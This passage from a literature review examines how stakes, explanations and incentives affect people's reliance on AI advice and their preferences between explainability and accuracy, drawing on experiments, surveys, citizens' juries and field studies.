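With AI advice, the raised-stakes group took significantly longer over each picture, by about 0.44 standard deviations. They were no more accurate, and they accepted significantly more of the wrong advice, even though they had more reason to be careful. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 70% of the time, earning part of the bonus at low stakes but presumably none at raised stakes.

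Johnson then looked at cases in which someone had made the right diagnosis alone but the AI gave the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right diagnosis. In the raised-stakes group, it made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32, or about 0.99 times the odds). Johnson concludes that people under raised stakes increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer, but the estimates better fit the milder conclusion that extra time didn't help them.

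Johnson suggests that people found their own diagnoses hard to verify and, under pressure, may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI. That would explain why the results differed from those with the mazes, where a patient person can always find the exit. It also fits the earlier finding that highlights helped least when people were unsure of the answer.

The study is small, and the groups differed on only one of its three performance measures, overreliance. Both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the ratings do not confirm that the story made one group take the task more seriously. No participants saw an explanation of the AI's advice, so the study did not test whether one would have helped.

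Higher stakes can improve accuracy even when people cannot be sure of the answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher with stakes than without them when people had no AI advice, and about 7 points higher when they had it. The two gains did not differ significantly. Stakes also made people more confident, but only when they had no advice.

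### Losing money over hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the cost of a mistake and the explanation. Their 302 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's advice, and then decided again. Each person judged eight reviews under each of these arrangements:

- **Baseline:** a right answer earned $0.50.
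- **Payment pressure:** a right answer earned $0.50 and a wrong one cost $0.80.
- **Time pressure:** a right answer earned $0.50 only if it came within 30 seconds.

The penalty raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw LIME highlights, and a third saw a short text written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever label the AI gave, so the text could sound equally reasonable whether the label was right or wrong. It also contained no information about how the AI had chosen the label.

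People who read the ChatGPT text became less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice when they faced the penalty. The fall was about 8% and remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.016). It was about 6% for people with no explanation, and Haduong and Smith mention no fall for people with highlights. Under time pressure, the ChatGPT group also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right.

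A persuasive but uninformative explanation may therefore be more dangerous under pressure. Haduong and Smith did not test this directly, because their statistical models included pressure and explanation only as separate effects. A significant fall in one group and a smaller fall in another are not enough to show that the groups differ.

The accuracy results are even harder to use. Haduong and Smith report that people with the ChatGPT text were significantly more accurate than the others, but a table in their appendix gives identical figures for all three groups, 52% before the advice and 54% after it. Trying harder could also do little to improve accuracy on this task, because people can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones and the researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

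Haduong and Smith stated in the title of an earlier version that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making. They ran different experiments for that version, paying Mechanical Turk workers either a fixed amount or an amount that depended on their performance. Without explanations, people with more at stake became significantly better at accepting correct advice. With LIME highlights, this gain was no longer significant, and people whose pay depended on performance kept fewer of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. For the latest version, Haduong and Smith recruited new participants and added the time limit and the ChatGPT text, and they no longer conclude that pressure is generally beneficial.

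### Poisonous mushrooms

de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, crossed explanation with risk in a game. Players decided whether to eat each of 12 mushrooms on the advice of an AI, and learned after each decision whether it had been a good one. In the high-risk version, one poisonous mushroom made their character ill and a second killed it. In the low-risk version, the character fell ill only after three. Players saw no explanation, LIME's feature scores, or counterfactuals. All of the 211 people in the analysis played twice, once with an AI that was 96% accurate and once with one that was 60% accurate.

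| | Accurate AI, low risk | Accurate AI, high risk | Poor AI, low risk | Poor AI, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (0 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.62 | 3.98 | 2.93 |
| Advice followed | 86% | 86% | 81% | 79% |

High risk significantly reduced people's stated trust, but only in the poor AI. People in the high-risk game were also less willing to let the poor AI make the next decision for them, yet they followed its advice about as often as people in the low-risk game.

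Measuring how often people followed the advice could have missed a real change. A cautious player would reject more advice to eat a mushroom and accept more advice to avoid one, and these changes would partly cancel out in the total. The same could happen at a bank if larger loans made officers reject more advice to approve and accept more advice to refuse.

LIME's scores seem to have helped players judge the AI. Players who saw them followed the accurate AI 93% of the time and the poor one 75% of the time, while players without an explanation followed each of them 84% of the time. But the scores also increased players' stated trust in both AIs, so de Brito Duarte and colleagues warn of overreliance. The players' behaviour is more reassuring than their trust ratings, although it does not show whether they rejected the right advice.

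Risk did not significantly change the effect of explanations on trust, on how well people felt they understood the AI, or on how they rated the information on screen. This is the most direct test here of whether explanations matter more when the stakes are higher, but each combination of risk and explanation had only 31 to 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

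Researchers in Linz, Austria, used a similar story in three larger studies. People imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew and using an app to identify the species from photographs. All the species had lookalikes. The first study, *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023), tested 410 people online. Those who also saw a heatmap and photographs of similar mushrooms made significantly more correct decisions. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no such effect.

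In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 328 visitors to an art festival, who searched for model mushrooms in an artificial indoor forest. The explanations again improved decisions, but this time did not significantly affect trust. According to *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, most visitors who received explanations said they looked mainly at the photographs of similar mushrooms.

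*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) then tested each kind of explanation separately with 501 people, and the similar photographs helped most. People can compare two mushrooms by eye, just as the factory workers in the study by Senoner and colleagues could compare a product with a faultless one. The Linz studies are good evidence that such explanations improve decisions in a task that people imagine to be dangerous. But the researchers never varied the danger, so the results do not show that explanations help more with deadly mushrooms than with harmless ones.

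### Bonuses and imagined danger

Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to serious harm, so they have to simulate it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of such experiments, warns that low-stakes tasks may not make people vulnerable enough for researchers to study trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say their results may not extend to decisions with serious consequences.

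The bonuses were small but could still matter to participants. In the maze study, eight right answers at $0.50 each would earn $4, as much as participants in most of the other studies received for the 20-minute session. Some of the penalties were weaker than they looked. Johnson paid everyone £4.50 in the end, though participants did not know this beforehand, and Haduong and Smith guaranteed at least $20 an hour regardless of mistakes. In the game by de Brito Duarte and colleagues, players received £2.50 whether or not their character died.

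A larger bonus would still differ from higher stakes in medicine or lending, because it changes only what the decision-maker earns. If a loan officer wrongly refuses a mortgage, the applicant bears most of the loss. The maze results are therefore better evidence of how the officer would respond to a bonus for good decisions than of how she would respond to a family losing a home. Responsibility for other people also brings guilt, legal liability and the need to justify decisions to a manager. These might make her check the advice more carefully, or follow it so that she can blame the system if something goes wrong.

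Despite this objection, the finding that pay can reduce overreliance still holds for answers that people can check. If fifty cents can get someone to trace a route through a maze, overreliance is not simply a fixed habit. But a much greater danger might not have a larger effect, or even the same effect, since Johnson's participants relied more on wrong advice when more was at stake. Johnson's result needs repeating with a larger group, but it is already a reason not to assume that people judge advice better because a case is serious.

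The benefits of highlighted routes and of photographs of similar mushrooms also still hold, because the people with and without them faced the same stakes, but they provide little evidence about the effects of higher stakes. The findings that higher stakes had no effect are much less secure. Risk may have left players' behaviour unchanged only because a cartoon character's death did not worry them, and the bonus for fact-checkers may have been too small to matter. None of these experiments showed that an explanation becomes more useful as mistakes become more serious.

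A bank could run a more realistic test by randomly showing or hiding explanations of an AI's advice while its loan officers judge both small overdrafts and large mortgages. The overdraft and mortgage files would have to be similarly difficult, and some of the advice would have to be wrong. To protect applicants, the bank could give wrong advice only on files it had already settled. But officers who recognised these files would know that nobody could be harmed, so the bank would have to mix the settled files with current applications without telling officers which were which.

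## What people say they want and what they choose

People may want explanations more when mistakes are more serious, even if the explanations are no more useful then. A government deciding what companies must explain has good reason to find out whether they do. Researchers have asked people how important explanations are, made them choose between explanation and accuracy, and offered them an explanation to see whether they would look at it. The results depend heavily on the method.

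### How important people say explanations are

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK, most of whom knew little about computer science. In the first five, people rated how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). In the last two, they had to trade off explainability against accuracy.

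| Study | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 170, US | Rate 20 real uses of AI | Median rating of 4, with higher ratings where stakes were higher |
| 1B | 258, US | Same, with "understandable" instead of "explainable" | 1.49 points higher at high stakes than at low stakes |
| 1C | 246, UK | Same as 1B | 1.52 points higher |
| 2 | 84, US | Rate five uses of AI, each at low and high stakes | 0.85 points higher |
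| 3A | 261, US | Rate the same five at four levels of accuracy | Slightly lower ratings for more accurate systems |
| 3B | 112, US | Trade explainability for accuracy, at both levels of stakes | Accuracy preferred, especially at high stakes |
| 3C | 1,344, US | Same, but each person saw one level of stakes | Same, with a smaller effect of stakes |

People in Study 1A rated explanation about as important for an AI that made recommendations to a human decision-maker as for one that decided on a human's behalf. The median importance rating was 5 for an AI that reviewed parole cases, 3 for one that reported political news and 2 for one that organised pictures.

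These three uses differ in many ways besides their stakes, so Study 2 varied the stakes within each of five uses. For example, an AI allocated vaccines for either a mild flu or a deadly one, and the vaccines were either plentiful or scarce. The other four uses were sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. High stakes raised the rated importance of explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, with a similar pattern in all five uses.

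Study 2 is good evidence that higher stakes themselves make people say explanation matters more. But it was small, and it excluded 36 of the 120 people recruited because they failed the comprehension checks. Each person also saw all four versions of a case, which made the differences between the versions obvious.

The instructions were to rate how important it was for an AI system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", so people gave up nothing by calling explainability extremely important. The same was true in Study 3A, where the systems were described as right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time and the average rating was at least 3.72 at every level.

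### Explanation against accuracy

In Studies 3B and 3C, people placed a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average, they placed it closer to the accurate end, and closer still when the stakes were high.

Nussberger and colleagues report that stakes had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations in Study 3B and 0.06 in Study 3C, compared with 0.33 on the ratings in Study 2. These figures look too low. The Study 2 ratings ran from 1 to 5, so their standard deviation cannot be above 2, and a difference of 0.85 points must be at least 0.4 standard deviations. For the slider studies, 3B and 3C, the test statistics imply effects of roughly 0.3 and 0.2. High stakes still changed the trade-off less than they changed the ratings, but probably by more than 0.06 standard deviations.

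People can consistently want explanations more and be less willing to pay for them in accuracy. Suppose a bank customer puts these values on an explanation and on a more accurate model:

| | Overdraft | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an explanation | $2 | $60 |
| Value of one more percentage point of accuracy | $0.50 | $30 |
| Accuracy she would give up for an explanation | 4 points | 2 points |

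She values an explanation thirty times as much for the mortgage, so she would rate it as more important. The ratings reflect this value (first row). But she also values accuracy sixty times as much, so she would give up only half as much accuracy for an explanation, and the slider reflects that amount (last row).

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans what they would want from AI that drives cars or allocates donated kidneys. People rated every quality on the list, including accuracy and truthful explanations, as more desirable in high-stakes cases. More than half said it was essential or very desirable to have a truthful account of the AI's actual decision process, which a surrogate model would not give them.

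The same survey asked people to choose among equally accurate systems. In 5 of 16 areas, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting, a clear majority preferred a system that reasons as a thoughtful person would and truthfully reports its reasoning. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was forecasting the weather or scheduling meetings. Since the systems were equally accurate, people gave up nothing by choosing the one they preferred, as with the ratings in Study 2.

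At the slider's extremes, an AI that is never right is useless however well people understand it, and one that is always right is attractive even if nobody can explain it. A preference for the accurate end is therefore weak evidence of whether hospital patients would choose a readable model that is right 88% of the time over a black box that is right 90% of the time. The positions in between had no stated error rates, so one person may have imagined a system in the middle as right half the time and another as right 80% of the time. The instructions also defined accuracy in terms of "mistakes", which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made accuracy seem more valuable.

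The effect of the stakes is more informative than the average slider position, because people used the same slider and definitions at both levels of stakes. This effect suggests that London's ethical case for accuracy would have some public support, but it does not show how much accuracy people would give up.

### Putting a price on explanations

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked for that amount directly, after people had tried using explanations. They ran 19 studies with 50 people in each, 950 in all. Each study tested one of four ways of explaining how a model classifies photographs:

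- **GradCAM** is a post-hoc method that highlights the areas of a photograph that contributed most to the prediction.
- **BagNet** is a model that adds up evidence from small patches of the photograph, so its highlights show how it reaches its prediction.
- **ProtoPNet** is a model that compares parts of the photograph with patches from earlier photographs, such as one bird's beak with another's.
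- **ProtoTree** is a model that makes similar comparisons one after another, in a decision tree.

In one task, people saw a prediction's explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the one they thought was correct, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The researchers hid the names of the predicted species so that people had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. These are the results for photographs of birds:

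| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct answer picked from four (model right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. GradCAM's better result in the last column covers only photographs the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people picked the correct answer 26.4% of the time with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet, both close to guessing.

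The three models designed to be interpretable did not clearly outperform the post-hoc method. ProtoTree's designers meant people to follow its comparisons, but people's judgements of how similar two patches looked barely correlated with the model's (0.06). People understood decision trees well enough, scoring 86.5% on a simple example.

At the end, people imagined choosing between the model they had just used and one that gave no explanation. They said how accurate the model without an explanation would have to be for them to prefer it.

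| Risk | Example | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Identifying birds for science or education | 6.2 points |
| Medium | Recognising goods at an automatic checkout | 8.2 points |
| High | Interpreting the scene around a self-driving car | 10.9 points |

If the explained model were right 85% of the time, people would want the unexplained one to be right almost 96% of the time before letting it drive a car. They would accept up to 11 more errors in every 100 decisions to get explanations, even though the explanations had barely helped them recognise errors.

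This seems to contradict the slider studies, because people asked for more accuracy in place of an explanation when the risk was higher. But the question may have measured how accurate people think any model should be in that setting. Someone who thinks any self-driving car should be right 99% of the time would probably answer "99%" whether or not she cared about explanations. Kim and colleagues did not ask how accurate the explained model would have to be in each setting, so they could not separate this general standard from the extra accuracy people wanted in place of an explanation. People also started with the explained model and said how much accuracy they would need to give it up, and people often ask for more to give something up than they would give to get it.

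The study gives stronger evidence that people like having explanations, even unhelpful ones, than that they value explanations more when the risk is high. A bank could test the second claim more clearly by offering customers the same choice for a small loan and then for a large one, for example between a readable model that is right 85% of the time and a black box that is right 90% of the time.

### Two citizens' juries

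van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people much longer to think. They organised two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear from experts and deliberate before voting on a question of policy. Eighteen people in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry met for five days. For each of four decisions, they chose among three AI systems:

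- **System A** gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts.
- **System B** gave a partial explanation, showing which factors mattered but not how, and was as accurate as human experts.
- **System C** gave no explanation but was more accurate than human experts.

| Decision | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Called an individual explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
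| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

Jurors chose accuracy in both medical cases but gave much more weight to explanation in criminal justice and job applications. Stakes alone don't account for this difference, since mistakes in stroke diagnosis and criminal justice can both do great harm. The last column is even harder to attribute to stakes, because fewer jurors thought an explanation was important for a stroke diagnosis than for a job application.

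The jurors' reasons suggest that it also mattered whether people would want an explanation or could use one. An unsuccessful job applicant can use an explanation to improve her chances next time, and an offender can use one to see what has to change. Jurors believed that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where people want to know that they have won, not the order in which the balls came up.

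Jurors also differed over what accuracy meant in each case. A patient either has had a stroke or has not, but jurors doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They worried that the data on recruitment and crime reflected past prejudice, which an explanation might help people detect. Some replied that human decisions are biased too and that AI could correct that bias.

Accuracy also benefits different people in different settings. A more accurate diagnosis helps the patient directly, while jurors thought more accurate recruitment would mainly help recruitment companies. Lending is similar to recruitment, because a more accurate model protects the bank from bad loans. It may also protect borrowers from debts they cannot repay, but applicants it refuses may have little reason to welcome its accuracy.

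The jurors were informed, but there were only 36 of them, and they had discussed the cases together. In the recruitment case, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or defendants.

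### Testing the domain

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) tested the effect of domain in a larger experiment. Each of 468 people acted as a deployer, an organisation that decides which AI system to use, and chose a system for one of four tasks: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme. All four are high-risk uses under the European Union's AI Act.

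The options had realistic levels of accuracy, unlike those on the slider. The shares below follow from the study's regression coefficients. They apply to people who read error rates instead of accuracy rates and did not have to justify their choice.

| Task | 75% accurate, fully transparent | 85% accurate, partly transparent | 95% accurate, not transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26% | 33% | 41% |
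| Criminal justice | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Hiring | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Credit | 39% | 34% | 27% |

The odds of choosing greater accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit, and about 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. This agrees with the juries' results, though here every participant read a written description of similar length and there were no witnesses. But the domain and the other two conditions in the experiment together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. People who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring how technology works were more likely to choose transparency.

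The experiment does not completely separate domain from stakes. The legal category "high-risk" covers harms of very different sizes, and Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may have seen medical errors as more serious. But an eye disease is not obviously worse than losing the chance of rehabilitation, so stakes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Study 2 by Nussberger and colleagues is better evidence that stakes matter too, because it varied the stakes within a single domain.

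In the experiment shown in the table, about 59% of the people choosing a medical system gave up at least 10 percentage points of accuracy for some transparency. In the juries, only 5 of 36 people chose a system with explanations for stroke, and only 3 did for kidneys. Jurors had heard from people the decisions would affect and knew how each system compared with human experts. Participants in the experiment spent about seven minutes on it and were told that all three systems were already in use elsewhere, so even the one that was wrong a quarter of the time may have seemed acceptable.

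Half the participants read that they alone were responsible for their choice and would have to justify it. They seemed more likely to choose accuracy, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers left out people who did not remember the instruction. The study therefore does not establish whether responsibility makes managers favour accuracy or explanation.

### When AI is at least as good as a doctor

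A Danish survey about medicine seems to give the opposite result to the juries. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, showed 1,027 adults 12 sets of three hospital AI systems each. The systems differed in six features, and people chose the one they preferred or none of them. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered:

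| Feature | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether a physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well the decision can be explained | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How well the system performs | 6.6% |
| Whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| Whether hospitals use it for very severe diseases | 1.5% |

In the survey by Ploug and colleagues, explanation had about four times the weight of performance, but the weights depend on the options people saw. The worst system in the survey performed as well as a physician, because the researchers assumed hospitals would not adopt anything worse. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. In the juries, by contrast, people had to accept accuracy below human level to get a full explanation.

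Each level of a feature in the survey has a score, called its utility, which allows a closer comparison. A higher utility means that the level made people more likely to choose a system.

| Explanation | Score | Performance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a physician's | 1.106 | Significantly better than a physician | 0.267 |
| Not as good as a physician's | −0.270 | Somewhat better | 0.052 |
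| None | −0.836 | As good as a physician | −0.319 |

A system like the juries' B, with a limited explanation and a physician's level of performance, scores −0.270 − 0.319 = −0.589. A system like C, with no explanation but much better performance, scores −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569. The Danish public would therefore be almost evenly divided between them. Jurors greatly preferred C in the medical cases, so the two studies' results still differ, but by less than you would expect from the overall weights. Most of the value Danes placed on explanation was for one as good as a physician's. Few post-hoc explanations would meet that standard, since a physician can answer questions and adapt the explanation to the patient.

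The 1.5% for severity measures whether people minded hospitals using a system for very severe diseases as well as milder ones, so it is not evidence that they ignore the stakes. The published weights do not show whether an explanation mattered more when a disease was severe.

People gave the most weight to having a physician responsible for the decision. This fits Buijsman's proposal that a person should be able to give full reasons for the final decision, even if an opaque system contributed to it. But people also gave considerable weight to explanation in its own right, so a hospital could not assume that putting a doctor in charge would satisfy them.

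Experts on other high-stakes systems may have different priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a similar study of industry experts choosing AI for maintaining aircraft turbines, in which performance had 61% of the weight in the experts' choices and explanation had 20%.

### Patients, doctors and observers

People's answers may also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. In *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz (2026) asked people to imagine themselves as a neutral observer, an affected patient or the attending physician when considering medical AI. Those who took the patient's position preferred accuracy more strongly than the others.

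This may help explain why the juries favoured accuracy in medicine, since jurors had heard from a patient and could easily imagine needing treatment themselves. It also fits a survey of 170 physicians, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, in which 88% preferred explainable AI, although they did not have to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors may have to justify a decision to a patient or a court, while patients are used to relying on doctors whose reasoning they cannot fully follow.

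In an additional experiment, Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in how important people thought explanation was when they imagined themselves as the patient and as the person responsible. But they didn't measure what people would give up for it. A patient and a doctor could both call explanation very important and still disagree about how many wrong diagnoses they would accept to get it. A hospital that consulted only its doctors might therefore choose a more readable and less accurate system than its patients would want.

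### Choosing not to look

Unlike the studies above, *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) had people use an AI system to make a real decision, and it examined what they did when they could see an explanation first. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk.

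According to *Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about the experiment, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction when given the option, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it.

Many people could have skipped the explanation because they lacked interest or did not want to read more. To test whether some were avoiding what it might reveal, Chan varied how participants earned their bonus. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, some received a fixed $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

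Chan's registered plan for the experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), included a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. In that version, the difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared. The people with a bonus at stake were therefore not just trying to save time. Many apparently preferred not to learn that the better-paying recommendation was based partly on race or gender.

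The explanations participants avoided could have changed their decisions. When an explanation showed that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to divide the loans equally instead of following the AI. Other participants could pay a small amount to reduce the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation. Their penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

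This deliberate avoidance explains only part of the gap between 80% and 45%. Making the bonus depend on repayment changed the share who avoided explanations by about 9 points, and many people with a fixed bonus also skipped them. Some of them may also have wanted to avoid evidence of discrimination, but others may have found the prediction sufficient.

The result shows that people can avoid explanations when they have money at stake in a decision and an explanation might make the profitable answer harder to accept. A loan officer with a sales target could be in that position. If she had to open a separate page to see the explanation, the bank could truthfully say it had provided one even if she never read it. The result does not show that people avoid explanations when more is at stake for the borrower, because the loans were the same size in both groups.

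Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between profit and fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the borrower a high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

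This information should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the AI had probably misjudged the borrower if the gap was the reason for its label, and that they should take the label more seriously if it had another reason. Yet the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. After a short tutorial walked them through the reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

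The amount people will pay for an explanation does not reliably indicate how much it would help them. Participants in the experiments by Kim and colleagues wanted explanations that barely helped them, and Chan found that people undervalued an explanation that would have helped.

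## Systems in use and the rules that govern them

In most experiments, researchers decide who sees an explanation, but in everyday use people usually have to stop what they are doing and look for one. Studies of people at home and at work therefore better show when people want an explanation enough to look for one, and what they rely on when they don't. Some laws give people a right to an explanation either way, and a few require more explanation when a decision has more serious effects.

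### Everyday systems

Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied what they call low-cost systems, which adapt their behaviour and appearance to the user. The 21 people they interviewed could often understand such a system without an explanation, and tended to think that looking at one wasn't worth the effort. They then had 14 people keep a diary for two weeks, and these participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

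This fits the cost-benefit account that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested with mazes. But an average of 7% can include a few occasions when people badly wanted an explanation, so it is a better argument for making explanations unobtrusive than for omitting them.

A later study gave people a readable model to live with. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, fitted a smart radiator valve in each of ten homes in England for seven weeks in early 2023. The valve set the room temperature according to the price of energy:

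target temperature = preferred temperature if energy were free − price sensitivity × price.

The model was simple, with only two numbers, which started as a preferred temperature of 22°C and a price sensitivity of 0.245°C per penny. It set a target of about 19°C at the average price of 12.5p per unit, and about 13.5°C at the highest price of 35p. Whenever someone changed the temperature by hand, the model adjusted both numbers.

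After about three weeks, the researchers began to attack the system. Each household faced six attacks, two of each kind, and earned a £10 voucher for each one it diagnosed.

| Attack | What the researchers did | What people could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open tampering | Entered 40 false settings of 7.5°C or 10°C within 20 minutes | False entries in the event log, a changed model, a cold room |
| Hidden tampering | Entered the same settings over an hour and kept them out of the log | A changed model, a cold room |
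| False prices | Tripled the price of energy for five hours | Odd prices on the screen, a cold room |

The 18 participants in McAreavey and colleagues' study generally understood what the model did. Some users of an earlier heating system had wrongly believed that it learned from the time of day instead of the price, but the researchers found nobody with that misconception. However, they found no clear evidence that participants understood how their own changes updated the model.

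People made little use of the most detailed explanations, a page of four interactive charts. Before the attacks began, they ranked this page the least used of six features. The charts showing the model's uncertainty confused them most, and one man said "four graphs for a radiator" were too much for him.

During the attacks, people relied much more on the event log, which had previously ranked second from last. A log does not require a readable model, since a black-box heating system could also record every price, setting and change. However, this log also showed how the model's two numbers had changed.

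The readable model did help a few people in ways that a list of settings could not. One woman caught a hidden attack because she noticed that a dial showing her price sensitivity was wrong, although the log contained nothing suspicious. Two others saw that the temperature was very low but correct for the price on the screen, and worked out that someone had falsified the prices. One of them also avoided a false alarm. She thought 15°C was suspicious until she saw on a chart that the model would choose it at a price of 30p.

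Other people misread the same displays. Some took a dial pointing to red as proof of an attack, though their own settings could also cause that. Almost all the participants had been to university or had similar education, and the researchers recruited nine of the ten households through personal contacts. If these people struggled with a model with two numbers, a typical bank customer is unlikely to get much from a chart of twenty numbers.

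The households had little to lose because the prices were simulated. A wrong setting meant a cold room but no higher bill, and several people admitted they paid less attention to the prices for that reason.

### Intensive care, heart clinics and fraud detection

Mistakes are much more serious in medicine, but doctors and nurses don't want an explanation of every output either. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient is likely to deteriorate.

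The clinicians interviewed saw little need for explanations of routine decisions such as allocating beds, ordering standard blood tests or giving pain relief. They wanted explanations more in complex or unfamiliar cases. One nurse contrasted moving a patient to another bed with diagnosing pneumonia, which staff might confuse with a chronic lung disease. The diagnosis is harder, but a mistake in it would also do more harm, so these interviews cannot show whether clinicians want explanations because a case is difficult or because it is serious.

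Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians gain experience with it. This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed each person only once. Eleven of the 14 had used decision-support software that did not rely on AI, and the other three had used no decision-support software at all. The conclusion therefore describes how clinicians expect their needs to change. A study that followed them for a year or two would test it much better.

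The researchers also showed each clinician two cases in which two post-hoc methods explained the same correct warning differently. In one case, only one of the methods identified the vital sign that had triggered the warning. Most clinicians were not very concerned, because they would examine the patient regardless of the explanation.

It is sensible to use an explanation as a suggestion of where to look first. But the warnings in both cases were right, so the exercise does not show how clinicians would react to a convincing explanation of a false alarm. Some clinicians judged the explanations by whether they matched their own view of the patient. A misleading surrogate could pass that test, just as Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogates satisfied law students because they included the facts the students expected.

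Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff to compare three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because they could read its graph at a glance. Participants found the short rules from Anchors too superficial. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, but these need careful handling, because a drug that lowers a blood test reading might lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

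Clinicians may not often get to choose between AI systems with and without explanations. Haas and colleagues cite a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals in which only 27.5% had received explanations of the AI systems they routinely used. They also cite a review of 213 studies of AI for heart disease, almost half of which had not evaluated their explanations.

The SHAP explanations that the heart specialists liked did not help fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a test in which the analysts reviewed past online purchases that the company already knew to be legitimate or fraudulent. They saw either the model's score alone or the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. None of the explanations improved their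 decisions.

This is stronger evidence than most online experiments provide, because the analysts were doing their usual kind of work on real transactions. It also agrees with Haag's finding that explanations add little on average to a model's advice. However, the purchases were in the past, so nobody lost money if an analyst made a mistake. Such a test could also miss a small benefit.

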